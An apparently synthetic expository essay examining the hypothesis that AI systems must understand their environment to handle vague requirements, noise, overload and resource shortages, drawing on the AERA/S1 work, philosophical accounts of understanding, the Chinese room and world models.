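# Does an AI system need to understand its environment to cope with vague requirements, noise, overload and scarce resources?

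## The hypothesis and the argument for it

Engineers build an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a certain range of conditions, and it may work very well within that range. Outside it, people give vague orders, sensors return false readings, requests arrive faster than the system can handle them, and time or power runs short. According to one hypothesis, a system can cope with such problems only if it understands its environment, meaning that it has an accurate model of how the things around it work and uses that model to predict, act and explain. The hypothesis grew mainly out of work from 2013 onwards at Reykjavik University in Iceland and at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Switzerland.

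Whether the hypothesis is true affects where a good deal of engineering effort should go. If it is true, a system that scores well on tests but has no model of its environment will eventually meet conditions in which it fails badly, and more practice on similar tests will not prevent this. If it is false, larger training sets, better filters and well-chosen rules may make a system just as reliable, whether or not it understands anything.

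### A delivery robot under pressure

Suppose a robot carries medicines, samples and equipment around a hospital. A nurse tells it to bring an infusion pump to Ward 6 "quickly". Dust has settled on its laser scanner, which now detects obstacles where the corridor is empty. Nine other calls come in the same minute, more than the robot's software can plan for in the time available. Its battery is at 12 per cent.

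The nurse's order is a requirement, meaning a statement of what the system should achieve or avoid. It is underspecified because "quickly" leaves open whether the robot may squeeze past a patient on crutches or abandon another errand halfway. (A training process can be underspecified too, when the examples fit several behaviours equally well.) The phantom obstacles are input noise, which covers random error, corruption and irrelevant material in what the system receives. The calls are input overload, which is more input than the system can process in the time it has. The weak battery is the fourth pressure, a resource shortage, which means too little time, computation, memory, energy or money to do the task in the usual way.

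The robot's environment is everything outside it that its inputs come from and its actions affect. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues on testing machines that must handle many kinds of task, describes an environment as a set of objects and the rules of their behaviour. Those objects may include other intelligent agents, so the nurse is part of the robot's environment, and working out what she meant by "quickly" is working out something about that environment. This explains why a vague order is on the same list as a dusty scanner.

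Robustness is how well performance holds up as conditions move away from those the system was built or trained for. Bieger and colleagues propose to measure it by increasing some kind of interference, such as sensor noise, and plotting how performance falls. They also want to know how the system fails. They think a machine that never breaks down is an unrealistic goal, so they ask for graceful degradation, in which performance falls gradually while the system detects the problem and takes a sensible step, such as asking for help or returning to a safer situation.

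An evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the robot stopped in the corridor because its software crashed or because it correctly registered that the scanner was unreliable and called a porter. Its deliveries fall to zero either way. Bieger and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in any sudden drop to zero, and note that an evaluator may have to study the system's behaviour and reasoning to resolve it. Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, later applied these ideas to software that would work beside air traffic controllers. They asked for the software to make good decisions in unfamiliar conditions, or at worst degrade gracefully, and to warn a human whenever it has low confidence in a decision.

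### A claim of necessity

The hypothesis is that, in situations nobody prepared it for, a system can cope with vague requirements, noise, overload and scarce resources only if it understands its environment. Coping means staying robust or at least degrading gracefully.

The hypothesis is that an AI system can cope with vague requirements, noise, overload and scarce resources only if it understands its environment. A single system that has no internal model but copes across a wide range of situations it was not prepared for would refute this, while successful systems that do have models would not prove it, however many there were.

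The converse, that U implies C, would make understanding sufficient, and it is almost certainly false. A robot with a perfect model of the hospital can't deliver anything if its battery is dead. In *About Understanding and Values*, a set of slides for a talk, the IDSIA researcher Bas Steunebrink made a similar point about ethics, that an agent must be compelled to adhere to a value as well as understand it. A weaker claim is that understanding helps, so that among otherwise similar systems, those with better models do better on average. This is far easier to support, and it can be true despite many exceptions. Most experiments comparing systems test this weaker claim, so readers should be wary of treating them as proof that understanding is necessary.

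The hypothesis also concerns the machine's own understanding rather than its engineer's. An engineer who knows hospitals can write a rule that sends the robot to its charger when its battery falls to 15 per cent, and the robot will then cope with a low battery many times without representing anything about batteries. Opponents of the hypothesis, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, think that well-designed responses to the world itself can handle a great deal. Its defenders reply that such a rule works only in situations the engineer foresaw.

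### The argument and its weak points

The steps of the argument are scattered over several papers. In order, they run:

1. Designers cannot list in advance every situation that the system will meet.
2. Memorised responses and learned correlations fail in situations outside the list.
3. Adapting an old response to a new situation requires knowing what made it work, and that takes a model of causes.
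4. Having such a model and using it is understanding.

One reason not to list every situation is that there are too many. Suppose the hospital's engineers distinguish five grades of each of the four pressures. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and with 20 kinds of cargo and 30 destinations the count reaches 375,000. The charging rule covers a large block of these, but it treats them all alike, including the case in which the robot is carrying blood for a transfusion and the operating theatre is two doors away. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that a rich environment keeps changing and may enter states that neither the system nor its designers have observed. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, similarly quotes Steunebrink as saying that "we cannot foresee what environments the agent will find itself in". The profile was written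 for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that ran the grant programme behind Steunebrink's research.

It would count against this premise if, over years of hospital deliveries, every incident fell under a case that the designers had written down or the training data contained. The premise is false in closed settings, as the Reykjavik group accept. Nivel and colleagues allow ordinary purpose-built components wherever engineers can define a component's job and surroundings well, because, they say, such solutions are always more efficient there. So the premise holds only in open environments, and a robot that runs on a fixed track through a locked basement may not be in one.

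Whether memorised responses fail outside the list depends on what has changed. Suppose the robot has learned that doors with a green light open when it approaches. This rule will still work in a new wing with the same doors, and will fail only if the light comes to mean something else. Bieger and colleagues cite image-recognition networks that rival people on some tasks but make mistakes on nonsense pictures or images that differ slightly from their training data. Those examples, which are about a decade old, show that such failures happen, but the premise requires more than that.

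Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) argue more broadly in *The Holon System* that a network trained by deep learning cannot accommodate change, because its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed once it is in use. They contrast it with a system that can do "work on command", for instance stop assembling one product and immediately start on another from a new specification. Their conclusion doesn't follow from fixed weights alone, because a language model with fixed weights still changes its behaviour with the text it receives, and can switch tasks when a user describes a new one. Whether it does so reliably under pressure needs testing.

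A system would count against the premise about memorised responses if it could be shown to store only associations between inputs and responses, yet still performed well in situations designed to break those associations. Showing this is difficult because defenders of the premise will be tempted to argue that any system that performs well must have a model. Unless investigators can check for a model without relying on the system's performance, the premise cannot be refuted.

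The argument depends mostly on the claim that adapting requires knowledge of causes. Suppose the robot usually gets through a fire door by waiting until somebody opens it. One night nobody comes. Software that has stored only "waiting, then open door" keeps waiting. Software with a model in which pressure on the wall plate opens the door can search for another way to press the plate, or call somebody who can. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) gives the general reason. A system can make some predictions from correlations alone, but to reach a goal it needs to know which of the things it controls will change the things the goal depends on.

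In the same paper, Thórisson and colleagues grant that a system may sometimes reach a goal through "hacks" and "back doors", without a proper causal model, which weakens the premise considerably. Trial and error can also work without one. A robot that presses everything near the door until it opens has adapted, though its software has no model of why the door opened. The best reply is that trials use up time and battery, and some trials in a hospital hurt people. In Steunebrink's designs, the system simulates an action before committing to it, so that a bad idea fails in the simulation first.

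This suggests a narrower and more plausible premise, that *fast and safe* adaptation requires a model of causes. Even this premise would be doubtful if a system without such a model, given the same experience, recovered from new faults as quickly and with as few accidents as a system with one.

Equating understanding with having and using a causal model is a definition, which no experiment can refute outright, but examples can show that it is a poor one. If a machine made decisions using an accurate causal model of the ward but could not explain any of them, many people would hesitate to say that it understands. Thórisson and colleagues would hesitate too, because in their formal account, understanding a thing requires being able to explain and re-create it as well as predict it and act on it.

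Even if all four premises hold, they may not apply to the pressures, because they concern situations outside the list and a pressure can be entirely familiar. An engineer who knows the statistics of the scanner's errors can filter most of them out. A queue that ranks calls by urgency can handle ordinary overload, and a charging rule can handle ordinary battery loss. None of these requires a causal model inside the robot. The argument applies when the pressures take unfamiliar forms or affect each other. For example, phantom obstacles can cause detours that drain the battery, and the charging rule then sends the robot to charge when it should be answering a call that can't wait, even though each part worked as designed.

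### Where the hypothesis came from

Nivel and his twelve co-authors set out in 2013 to design a controller that would get better at its job in "underspecified circumstances" by modelling itself and its environment as it gained experience. They called the design the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, or AERA. They started from the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

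Nivel and colleagues laid down nine requirements for the design. Among other things, the system must model its environment to adapt to changes in it, and model itself, partly so that it can shift effort to its most urgent goals when resources run low. It must also control its attention, because the environment contains more stimuli than it can process, and tolerate incomplete, uncertain and inconsistent information. They even want the system to model its own sensors and motors as if they were part of the environment, so that it can recognise when one of them fails. The delivery robot would then recognise dust on its scanner as a problem with the scanner, whereas a simpler machine would register only obstacles.

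AERA belongs to a wider class of systems that Steunebrink named experience-based AI, or EXPAI. Such a system changes itself in very small, tentative and reversible steps, checks each change against what happens afterwards, and drops the changes that fail. He proposed this as an alternative to requiring a mathematical proof that a change is safe before the system makes it. In his view, such proofs rest on idealised descriptions that the real world will not match.

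The four pressures do not stand together as a list in the sources where one might expect to find them:

- In Kumar's profile, Steunebrink mentions unforeseeable environments and shortages of energy, time and inputs, but neither noise nor vague requirements.
- His slides on understanding and values mention underspecified requirements and too few resources. They also make "pressure" one of five ingredients of a test, without saying which pressures he has in mind.
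- In a later talk, Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, which reuses the title of the 2013 report, speaks of limits set by tasks, ethics, resources and knowledge. He recommends repeated "pressure tests", again with no list.
- The abstract and notes of the paper by Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, contain no such list either.

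Bieger and colleagues come closest to covering all four conditions. In one discussion of robustness, they list noise, distraction, parallel tasks, strain on the system's components, and scarcity of time, energy and knowledge, but they leave out vague requirements.

"Only if" is also stronger than much of what the group published. Nivel and colleagues write that their system *must* model its environment, but they state this as a design requirement. Bieger and colleagues say that understanding "seems central" to general intelligence and is particularly important for new tasks, but they don't call it indispensable. By 2022 Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel were asking for more. They wanted a system to have a causal model of how its sensors and effectors relate, to keep that model up to date in a complex and noisy world, and to extend it to the system's own memory capacity, battery life and lifting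 capacity. They report no experiments to support this.

### What the prototype learned

The programme's main experimental evidence comes from S1, a prototype that runs on AERA. S1 begins with a small "seed" containing a few commands such as grab and release, some categories for sensory data, initial models of what the commands do, and a handful of top-level goals. It then builds its own models. Each model consists of two patterns, and when something matches the left-hand pattern, S1 predicts an instance of the right-hand one. S1 also uses the models in reverse. If the right-hand pattern matches a goal, S1 takes the left-hand pattern as a sub-goal.

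When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, S1 searches recent events for possible explanations and builds candidate models from them. Models that keep predicting correctly run more often, and the system discards the poor ones. S1 assumes, as a heuristic, that earlier events cause later ones, and Nivel and colleagues call the process closer to guessing than to proving. They also acknowledge that S1 has difficulty with hidden causes. This is in slight tension with the premise that adaptation requires a model of causes, because S1's models begin as regularities in time and can be called causal only to the extent that they prove reliable in use.

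In the first experiment, S1 watched two of the system's developers, who appeared as avatars at a virtual table with coloured cubes and spheres. One asked the other to pick things up and put them "there" while pointing. After about two and a half minutes and 17 turns, S1 could play either role, and Nivel and colleagues found no errors in its performance.

The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and objects such as a glass bottle and an aluminium can. S1 started with no grammar and watched for about 20 hours, or roughly 8,000 turns. It learned word order, turn-taking, gestures, suitable answers to questions, and how to use "it" and "this". The 2013 report again lists zero errors, but in their 2016 paper on the interview experiment, Thórisson and colleagues count four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances and no other errors.

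One episode comes close to testing how S1 copes with a shortage of time. S1 had seen the interviewer cut the other person short when time was running out. Later, when S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately took too long over the first questions, which S1 had never seen happen. S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun. This was a sensible response, and S1's models explain it well. But it is only one episode, and a simple rule about minutes per question could have produced the same interruption.

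The experiments barely tested the other pressures. The speech recogniser reported many words that nobody had spoken, so the designers restricted its output to the 100 permitted words, which removed much of the noise before it reached S1's models. Thórisson and colleagues list susceptibility to noise among their open issues. AERA already had working machinery for modelling itself, which Nivel and colleagues intended for times of scarce resources, but they did not use it in S1.

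Neither team reports comparing S1 with an otherwise identical system that had no models. Nivel and colleagues compared S1's conversations with those between two humans, using a statistical method for finding recurring patterns in the timing of events. They also noted that its pace was closer to human conversation than that of Gandalf, an earlier dialogue agent. S1 is decent evidence that a machine can learn a fairly rich task by building models of what it watches. Showing that S1 could not have learned the task without models would have required training a second machine, with no models, on the same 20 hours of dialogue.

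## What it means for a system to understand something

If the argument's last premise is true, S1 understood interviews at least a little, because it built and used models of them. A sceptic could accept all the experiment's results and still deny this, perhaps because S1 has never held a bottle or because it presumably has no experiences.

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives an example of this kind of disagreement. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because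 it predicts them better. Another prefers EQUATION because its formula captures something about why the distances are what they are.

The two scientists agree about the scores but disagree about whether a score *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* of something inside the program. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that many disputes about AI and understanding similarly depend more on philosophical criteria than on findings. He mentions the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that language models understand language as people do, and adds that Hinton does not appear to define the word.

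A claim about understanding must also specify which system understands and what it understands. The whole environment is too broad, since a robot can deliver an infusion pump without understanding the hospital's accounts. The hypothesis is more sensible if it covers only what is relevant to a given pressure, such as which calls can wait when too many arrive. Chen and colleagues point out that the system can be a trained program alone, the same program with tools or human help, or the program and its helper as a unit. A robot that calls a porter whenever its scanner fails may understand very little, while the robot and the porter together understand enough to cope.

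### Understanding as ability

Some accounts equate understanding with what a system can do. Followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein hold that somebody understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever goes on in their head. Behaviourists say something similar about mental states in general. AI researchers often seem to take this view when they call a test score a measure of "language understanding", although many of them treat the score as a sign of a broader ability.

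A supporter of an ability account can still favour EQUATION over LOOK-UP. If the table has entries for whole seconds only, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres. The supporter can therefore say that understanding is the ability to perform well on new cases as well as familiar ones. But it is hard to decide which new cases count. EQUATION does well in a vacuum and badly with feathers in air, and no finite list of tests determines whether it understands falling objects in general or only dense ones.

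In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg reject ability accounts of understanding because performance and understanding can each occur without the other. Somebody can complete a task by following instructions they don't understand, and a pharmacist who has lost her voice can't answer a question about a dose, though she understands it. A supporter of the ability account can reply that what matters is her ability to answer if her voice returned. But then the account depends on what she could do in conditions that nobody has observed, and the natural explanation of why she could do it is something inside her.

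### Understanding as an accurate internal model

The Reykjavik group (Thórisson and colleagues) define understanding by a system's internal models. They start with a phenomenon, Φ, which can be any part of the world, whether a process, an object or a state of affairs. Φ has elements, connected by relations such as cause and effect or part and whole. *Inward* relations connect the elements of Φ with each other, and *outward* relations connect them with other things. How well a system understands Φ depends on how many of Φ's elements its models represent (*completeness*) and how correctly they represent the relevant ones (*accuracy*). Both come in degrees, so understanding does too.

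Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding*, illustrate inward and outward relations with a full adder, a small electronic circuit that adds three binary digits (each 0 or 1). Its two outputs give the total in binary, from 00 for zero to 11 for three. Inside, simple components called logic gates combine the signals, and the wiring between them is among the adder's inward relations. If the adder is part of a calculator, the connection from its "carry" output to the next adder is an outward relation. Whether a relation is inward or outward depends on the phenomenon one has picked, because a wire between two gates is inward for the adder and outward for either gate.

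Somebody who knows only the inward relations understands how the adder works but not what it is for, while somebody who knows only the outward relations could use it in a calculator with little idea of how it works. For Bieger and Thórisson, perfect understanding means capturing both kinds accurately and completely, though they don't expect anyone to know all the outward relations of a complex phenomenon, because there may be too many.

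The adder also shows why a system's internal representation might matter for robustness. Three binary inputs have only 2³ = 8 combinations, so an eight-row table gives every answer of a working adder (ignoring the delays that Bieger and Thórisson add to make the example harder). While the adder works, asking for sums cannot distinguish a system that has only this table from one that has a model of the gates. Now suppose the gate producing the carry digit fails and always gives 0. The four rows with two or three 1s among the inputs become wrong, and the system with only the table must observe all four again. The system with the model can change one element and derive the new answers.

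Thórisson and colleagues therefore treat prediction, action, explanation and re-creation as evidence about a system's models, not as understanding itself. But they also define a model as an information structure that *can be used* for those same four purposes, so an accurate diagram of the adder that the system never consulted would not qualify. Their account is mainly about what is inside the system, but it includes a requirement about use.

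That requirement is reasonable. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say this person understands the law.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a less demanding account that does not require knowledge of causes. On this account, a system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect parts of the model to parts of the target, and the system can derive predictions from the model. The links may be mundane, such as the procedure that turns light into pixel values.

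To separate modelling from memorising, Freeborn uses the idea of compression. Let L(D) be the length, in bits, of a plain list of the data. Let L(H) be the length of a rule, and L(D|H) the length of whatever one must add to recover the data once one has the rule. The rule compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D).

EQUATION stores a thousand measured falls as one short formula and a list of small corrections, whereas a table needs a thousand full entries and grows with every new measurement. Freeborn thinks compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a system can also compress its data by exploiting a coincidence. For example, a program can use a very short rule to recognise cows by the grass behind them.

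In one of Freeborn's experiments, the same kind of network moved from memorising to modelling. He trained a small network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered almost all of those pairs correctly but kept failing on most of the others. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent, a sudden change that researchers call "grokking". Freeborn then examined the scores that the trained network gave to each possible answer and found a simple repeating pattern, as one would expect if the scores depended only on the sum of the two numbers. He cites earlier work in which Nanda and colleagues traced a compact procedure for this task inside a similar network.

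The experiment is evidence that neural networks can do more than memorise. But it is an unusually easy case, because the target follows one exact rule and the training penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems typically have a "fractured" understanding, made up of regularities that each hold in some region and fail outside it. If he is right, the question of whether such a system understands its environment will rarely have a yes-or-no answer, and the system may cope well with one form of noise but fail under another.

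There is some evidence of internal structure in large language models as well. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its aspects connect. They distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name, its description and a photograph of it.
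- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into particular facts, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as in the grokking experiment.

Their main example of the conceptual level comes from a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

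Changing the pattern changed the answers, so the pattern plays a causal role and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge. This doesn't show that the model uses the feature correctly in ordinary conversation, and a concept of a bridge involves much less than a model of how bridges behave under load. Beckmann and Queloz stress that such features exist alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts in the same model, so a correct answer could come from any of these.

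Philosophers disagree about whether false assumptions can be part of someone's understanding. Physicists, for example, understand a good deal about motion by imagining surfaces without friction, which don't exist. Freeborn asks only that a model be adequate for its purpose. A floor plan that is wrong by a few centimetres is good enough for the hospital robot to choose a route, but relying on it to squeeze past a patient on crutches may be dangerous.

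### Understanding as a grasp of causes

On some accounts, understanding requires more than a model that predicts well. According to the philosopher James Woodward, "seeing how things connect" means being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" EQUATION can answer some of these questions. An object on Earth falls about 44 metres in three seconds, and putting the Moon's weaker gravity into the formula changes the answer to about 7 metres. LOOK-UP has no entry for the Moon, however many measurements from Earth it holds.

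A system can predict well and still get these questions wrong. Say the hospital dims its corridor lights at night, and the robot receives 20 calls an hour when the lights are bright and 4 when they are dim. A model that has learned this pattern will forecast the robot's workload well. But if an electrician dims the lights at noon, the model will predict 4 calls and 20 will arrive. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the model has learned P(calls | dim), the probability of calls given that one *observes* dim lights. Predicting the effect of the electrician's action requires P(calls | do(dim)), the probability of calls if somebody *makes* the lights dim.

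Freeborn mentions a causal version of his account but does not develop it. Thórisson and colleagues treat causes as essential to understanding. Their argument from reaching goals is persuasive about acting in unfamiliar situations, but less persuasive as a reason to define understanding that way. The robot that has noticed the daily rhythm of calls knows something true and useful about its environment, and it seems arbitrary to say it understands nothing until it knows why the rhythm exists. It is more natural to say it understands the rhythm a little, and would understand it better if it knew that people sleep at night.

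### Understanding as experience or contact with the world

Other accounts add a condition that neither performance nor an internal model can satisfy, such as experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't felt something she would need to feel to fully understand the word.

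Another condition concerns a system's history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met Alex B., who is so similar to Alex that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Many people would say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., even though its internal state fits both equally well.

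People who argue that understanding requires a body, or "grounding" in perception and action, often combine these ideas. In their view, a program trained only on text might write sensibly about strawberries without understanding them, because it has never seen or tasted one. Opponents reply that the people who wrote the text had seen strawberries, and that this indirect connection is enough. Thórisson and Kremelberg instead call knowledge "grounded" when the system has been able to verify it for itself. A language model that tests its claims with a tool could have some grounded knowledge in this sense.

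Experience might also matter as a way to build a model. Chen and colleagues suggest that one may only be able to acquire an accurate model of love by feeling it. If so, understanding love would consist of having the model, which the feeling causes. This claim about how systems learn would be false if a system acquired the same model in some other way.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the book gives as a reply, and passes them back. His replies are so good that the people outside believe he understands Chinese.

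Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, since both apply rules to symbols without using their meaning. Because the man doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the output.

According to the *systems reply*, the whole arrangement of man, book and notes understands Chinese, and the man is only one component, like a chip in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that the whole arrangement would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the systems reply can say that this begs the question, because the man's reports in English may be no evidence of what the memorised rules accomplish.

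On an ability account, the room as a whole understands Chinese if it replies appropriately to enough new messages. On an account that requires experience, it doesn't, unless a room can feel something. On the internal-model accounts, the answer depends on what is in the book. If the book pairs each message with a fixed reply, the room has no model of what the messages are about. If the book instead makes the man keep notes that track who owns which shop and what would happen if it burned down, the room contains a model of those events, and on a causal account the part about the fire matters most. The man can't read that model, but he needn't be the one who understands. The systems reply is much more convincing for the second kind of book than for the first.

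If Searle is right and the room also copes with every message it receives, the room is a counterexample to the hypothesis because it copes without understanding. Thórisson and Kremelberg agree that the room doesn't really understand, but they doubt that it could do its job. The rules would have to cover anything that people can write about, and a list of that size could not exist in practice. To shorten the list, the room would need general rules and a way to reason with them. Because the world changes, it would also need to be able to produce new rules from observation.

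They add that the room would have the beginnings of true understanding if it acquired its table by itself and kept checking and updating it. On a strict internal-model account this seems wrong, because a table that corrects itself is still a table. Correcting the table would certainly help the room cope, but that is a separate question from whether the room understands.

### A table with an entry for everything

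A simpler machine makes the objection about size easier to assess. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that appears intelligent because it stores a suitable response for every point in every conversation it could have. It looks up the conversation so far in a table and gives the stored response, without doing any reasoning.

A delivery robot could work this way in principle. Let it make 20 yes-or-no observations at each step, such as whether the corridor is clear, whether the battery is low and whether somebody is calling. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible observations at a single step. Over ten steps the number of possible histories is

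(2²⁰)¹⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

The table needs an entry for each of these histories, plus entries for shorter histories, which add only about one part in a million. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per entry, the table would need the material of more than ten billion Earths. With four more steps, it would need more atoms than the observable universe is usually estimated to contain, about 10⁸⁰.

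Most of these histories will never happen, since corridors don't become blocked and clear again at random. But leaving them out would still leave too many to store. If only a thousand of the million observations were realistic at each step, ten steps would give 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ histories, which would take up a million million million terabytes at one byte each. Whoever decided which histories to leave out would also need to know a great deal about hospitals.

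Suppose nevertheless that somebody had such a table, with a good response to every history. The robot would handle phantom obstacles, crowded queues and a failing battery as well as any robot could for the period the table covers. It would understand the hospital on an ability account but not on an internal-model account, because the table contains nothing from which the robot could work out what a corridor is or what would happen if one closed. On the internal-model account, the robot would therefore be robust without understanding, so the hypothesis can't be a truth of logic and must be a claim about machines with limited memory.

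Limited memory rules out the complete table, but its replacement need not be a model. Three rules can assign a response to all 2²⁰⁰ histories while taking up very little memory: stop if something is in the way, otherwise go to the charger if the battery is low, otherwise answer the next call. Even a full table based only on the current observation would need about a million entries, which a modern chip can easily store. The rules and this smaller table are compressions of a kind, but they compress the robot's responses without describing the hospital.

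Like the charging rule, these three rules give the same response to many situations that need different ones. Counting histories doesn't settle whether a longer but manageable set of rules could make all the distinctions that matter without amounting to a model of the hospital.

### How the hypothesis can become circular

Thórisson and Kremelberg describe two common arguments that make understanding irrelevant. One is that if a machine performs a task, it must understand the task. The other is that machines can't understand anything, so any task a machine performs must not require understanding. Either argument lets people decide whether a machine understands without examining it.

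The hypothesis can be circular in the same way. If "understanding" means the ability to cope with new conditions, the hypothesis becomes the claim that a system can cope with new conditions only if it can cope with new conditions. No experiment could refute this, and an engineer would learn nothing from it about what to build.

If "understanding" instead requires experience, behavioural tests would have no bearing on the hypothesis. Two robots might have the same design and the same delivery record even though only one of them has experiences. How they cope would not show which one it was, and, as Chen and colleagues note, there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

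If understanding requires the right history, the hypothesis is false in principle. The AI therapist would be in the same internal state whichever Alex had trained it, so it would advise Alex B. exactly as well as it advises Alex. But on the historical account it doesn't understand Alex B., so it would cope without understanding. That is only because the account makes understanding depend on something that can't affect what the system does next.

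More often the circularity is partial and harder to notice. Freeborn's test for whether a system has merely memorised its data requires its predictions to stay about the same when irrelevant features change. This is sensible, but it builds a form of robustness into the definition of understanding. Strictly, it makes it true by definition that any system that understands is somewhat robust, whereas the hypothesis is the converse, that a robust system must understand. The definition still causes trouble when investigators compare systems. If they classify a robot as lacking understanding because dust on its scanner confused it, they can't then use that classification to explain why it failed in the dust.

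Thórisson and Kremelberg's definition has nearly the same problem. They reserve "true" or general understanding for systems that can model any new subject and extend their knowledge on their own. Such a system already has much of what it needs to cope with situations its designers didn't foresee.

To keep the hypothesis testable, researchers can look for a model while the robot is working in ordinary conditions, for instance by searching its internal activity for a representation of where people are in the corridor. They can then alter that representation. If the robot changes its route in response, it uses the model. They would add noise, overload the robot with calls or drain its battery only after these tests. If robots without a model of the corridor coped just as well as robots with one across many unforeseen conditions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

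The internal-model account, with the requirement that the system use its model, is the most useful for this purpose. From here on, as in the hypothesis, "understanding" means having a model accurate enough for the goals in question and using it to predict, act and explain. A system with a good predictive model but no knowledge of causes still understands its environment, though less well than one that also knows the causes. The ability to re-create a phenomenon, which Thórisson and colleagues also ask for, can serve as further evidence of understanding.

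This definition leaves out things many people care about. It doesn't cover whether a machine feels anything, and a patient who wants a nurse to understand her probably wants more than an accurate model of her symptoms. It also ignores where a model came from, so a robot given a correct floor plan can understand a building as well as one that drew its own. The requirement to explain is awkward too. Freeborn points out that a physicist can catch a ball without being able to write down how she did it, and he counts this as tacit understanding. Under the working definition, she partly understands the ball's flight, because she predicts it and acts on it even if she can't explain it.

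Finally, almost any mechanism that responds reliably to its surroundings contains something that corresponds to them. If the position of a thermostat's metal strip counts as a model of the room's temperature, then very simple devices understand their environments, and the hypothesis is true but hardly worth stating.

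## Internal models, from thermostats to causal models

Whether a thermostat understands the room it heats depends partly on how much a model has to contain. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict the consequences of actions, and that one can view even a rule for choosing actions as containing an implicit model. A useful way to sort internal models is by the questions a system can answer with them.

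### Records, transition models and causal models

The weakest kind of internal model is a record of the current state. The delivery robot has one if it stores that the door to Ward 6 is shut and that its battery is at 12 per cent. In Zhu's notation, the environment at time t is in state sₜ, which the robot usually can't observe in full. The robot has only its history of observations o and actions a, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A record is whatever the robot extracts from this history about the present state, such as that the lift behind it is out of order.

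A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the action, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The robot can use it to predict that pressing the wall plate will probably open the door, chain several predictions together, and compare two routes before it moves.

A causal model also lets a robot predict what would change if somebody altered part of the environment. If the robot represents that the plate closes a circuit, the circuit powers a motor and the motor moves the door, it can work out that the plate won't work in a power cut, even if it has never experienced one. A transition model learned entirely from working doors gives the robot no reason to expect this.

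The boundary between the last two kinds is blurred, because a transition model already contains something about the effects of actions. How much depends on where the data came from. Suppose human porters run only in emergencies, when colleagues hold the doors for them. A robot that learns from records of these porters may predict that running makes doors open, which is the same mistake as with the dimmed corridor lights.

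Models of the same kind can also be organised well or badly. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated agent 27 objects, labelled only with numbers, and six experiments to perform on them. Three hidden properties (mass, size and charge) determined all the results. An agent can memorise the 27 × 6 = 162 correct answers, or it can discover that two of the experiments always depend on the same property, and so use how far an object stretches a spring to predict how it will move when struck. Ried and colleagues think it natural to say that only the second agent understands its environment. They report that agents with identifiable variables for such properties did noticeably better at applying their knowledge to new experiences.

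Ried and colleagues looked for the variables inside the agent, which matters because an observer can often invent a model that fits a system's behaviour even if the system doesn't contain that model. An engineer who sees the hospital robot go to its charger at 15 per cent might write down "it knows that flat batteries stop robots". But the robot may have only a policy, meaning a rule that turns its history and task into an action. Altering what the robot stores, as in the corridor test, would show whether it has a model of its own.

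### A heated room

A heating controller is simple enough to check for a model completely. Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, T_out the temperature outside and u the heat supplied, with time in hours:

dT/dt = −(T − T_out) + u.

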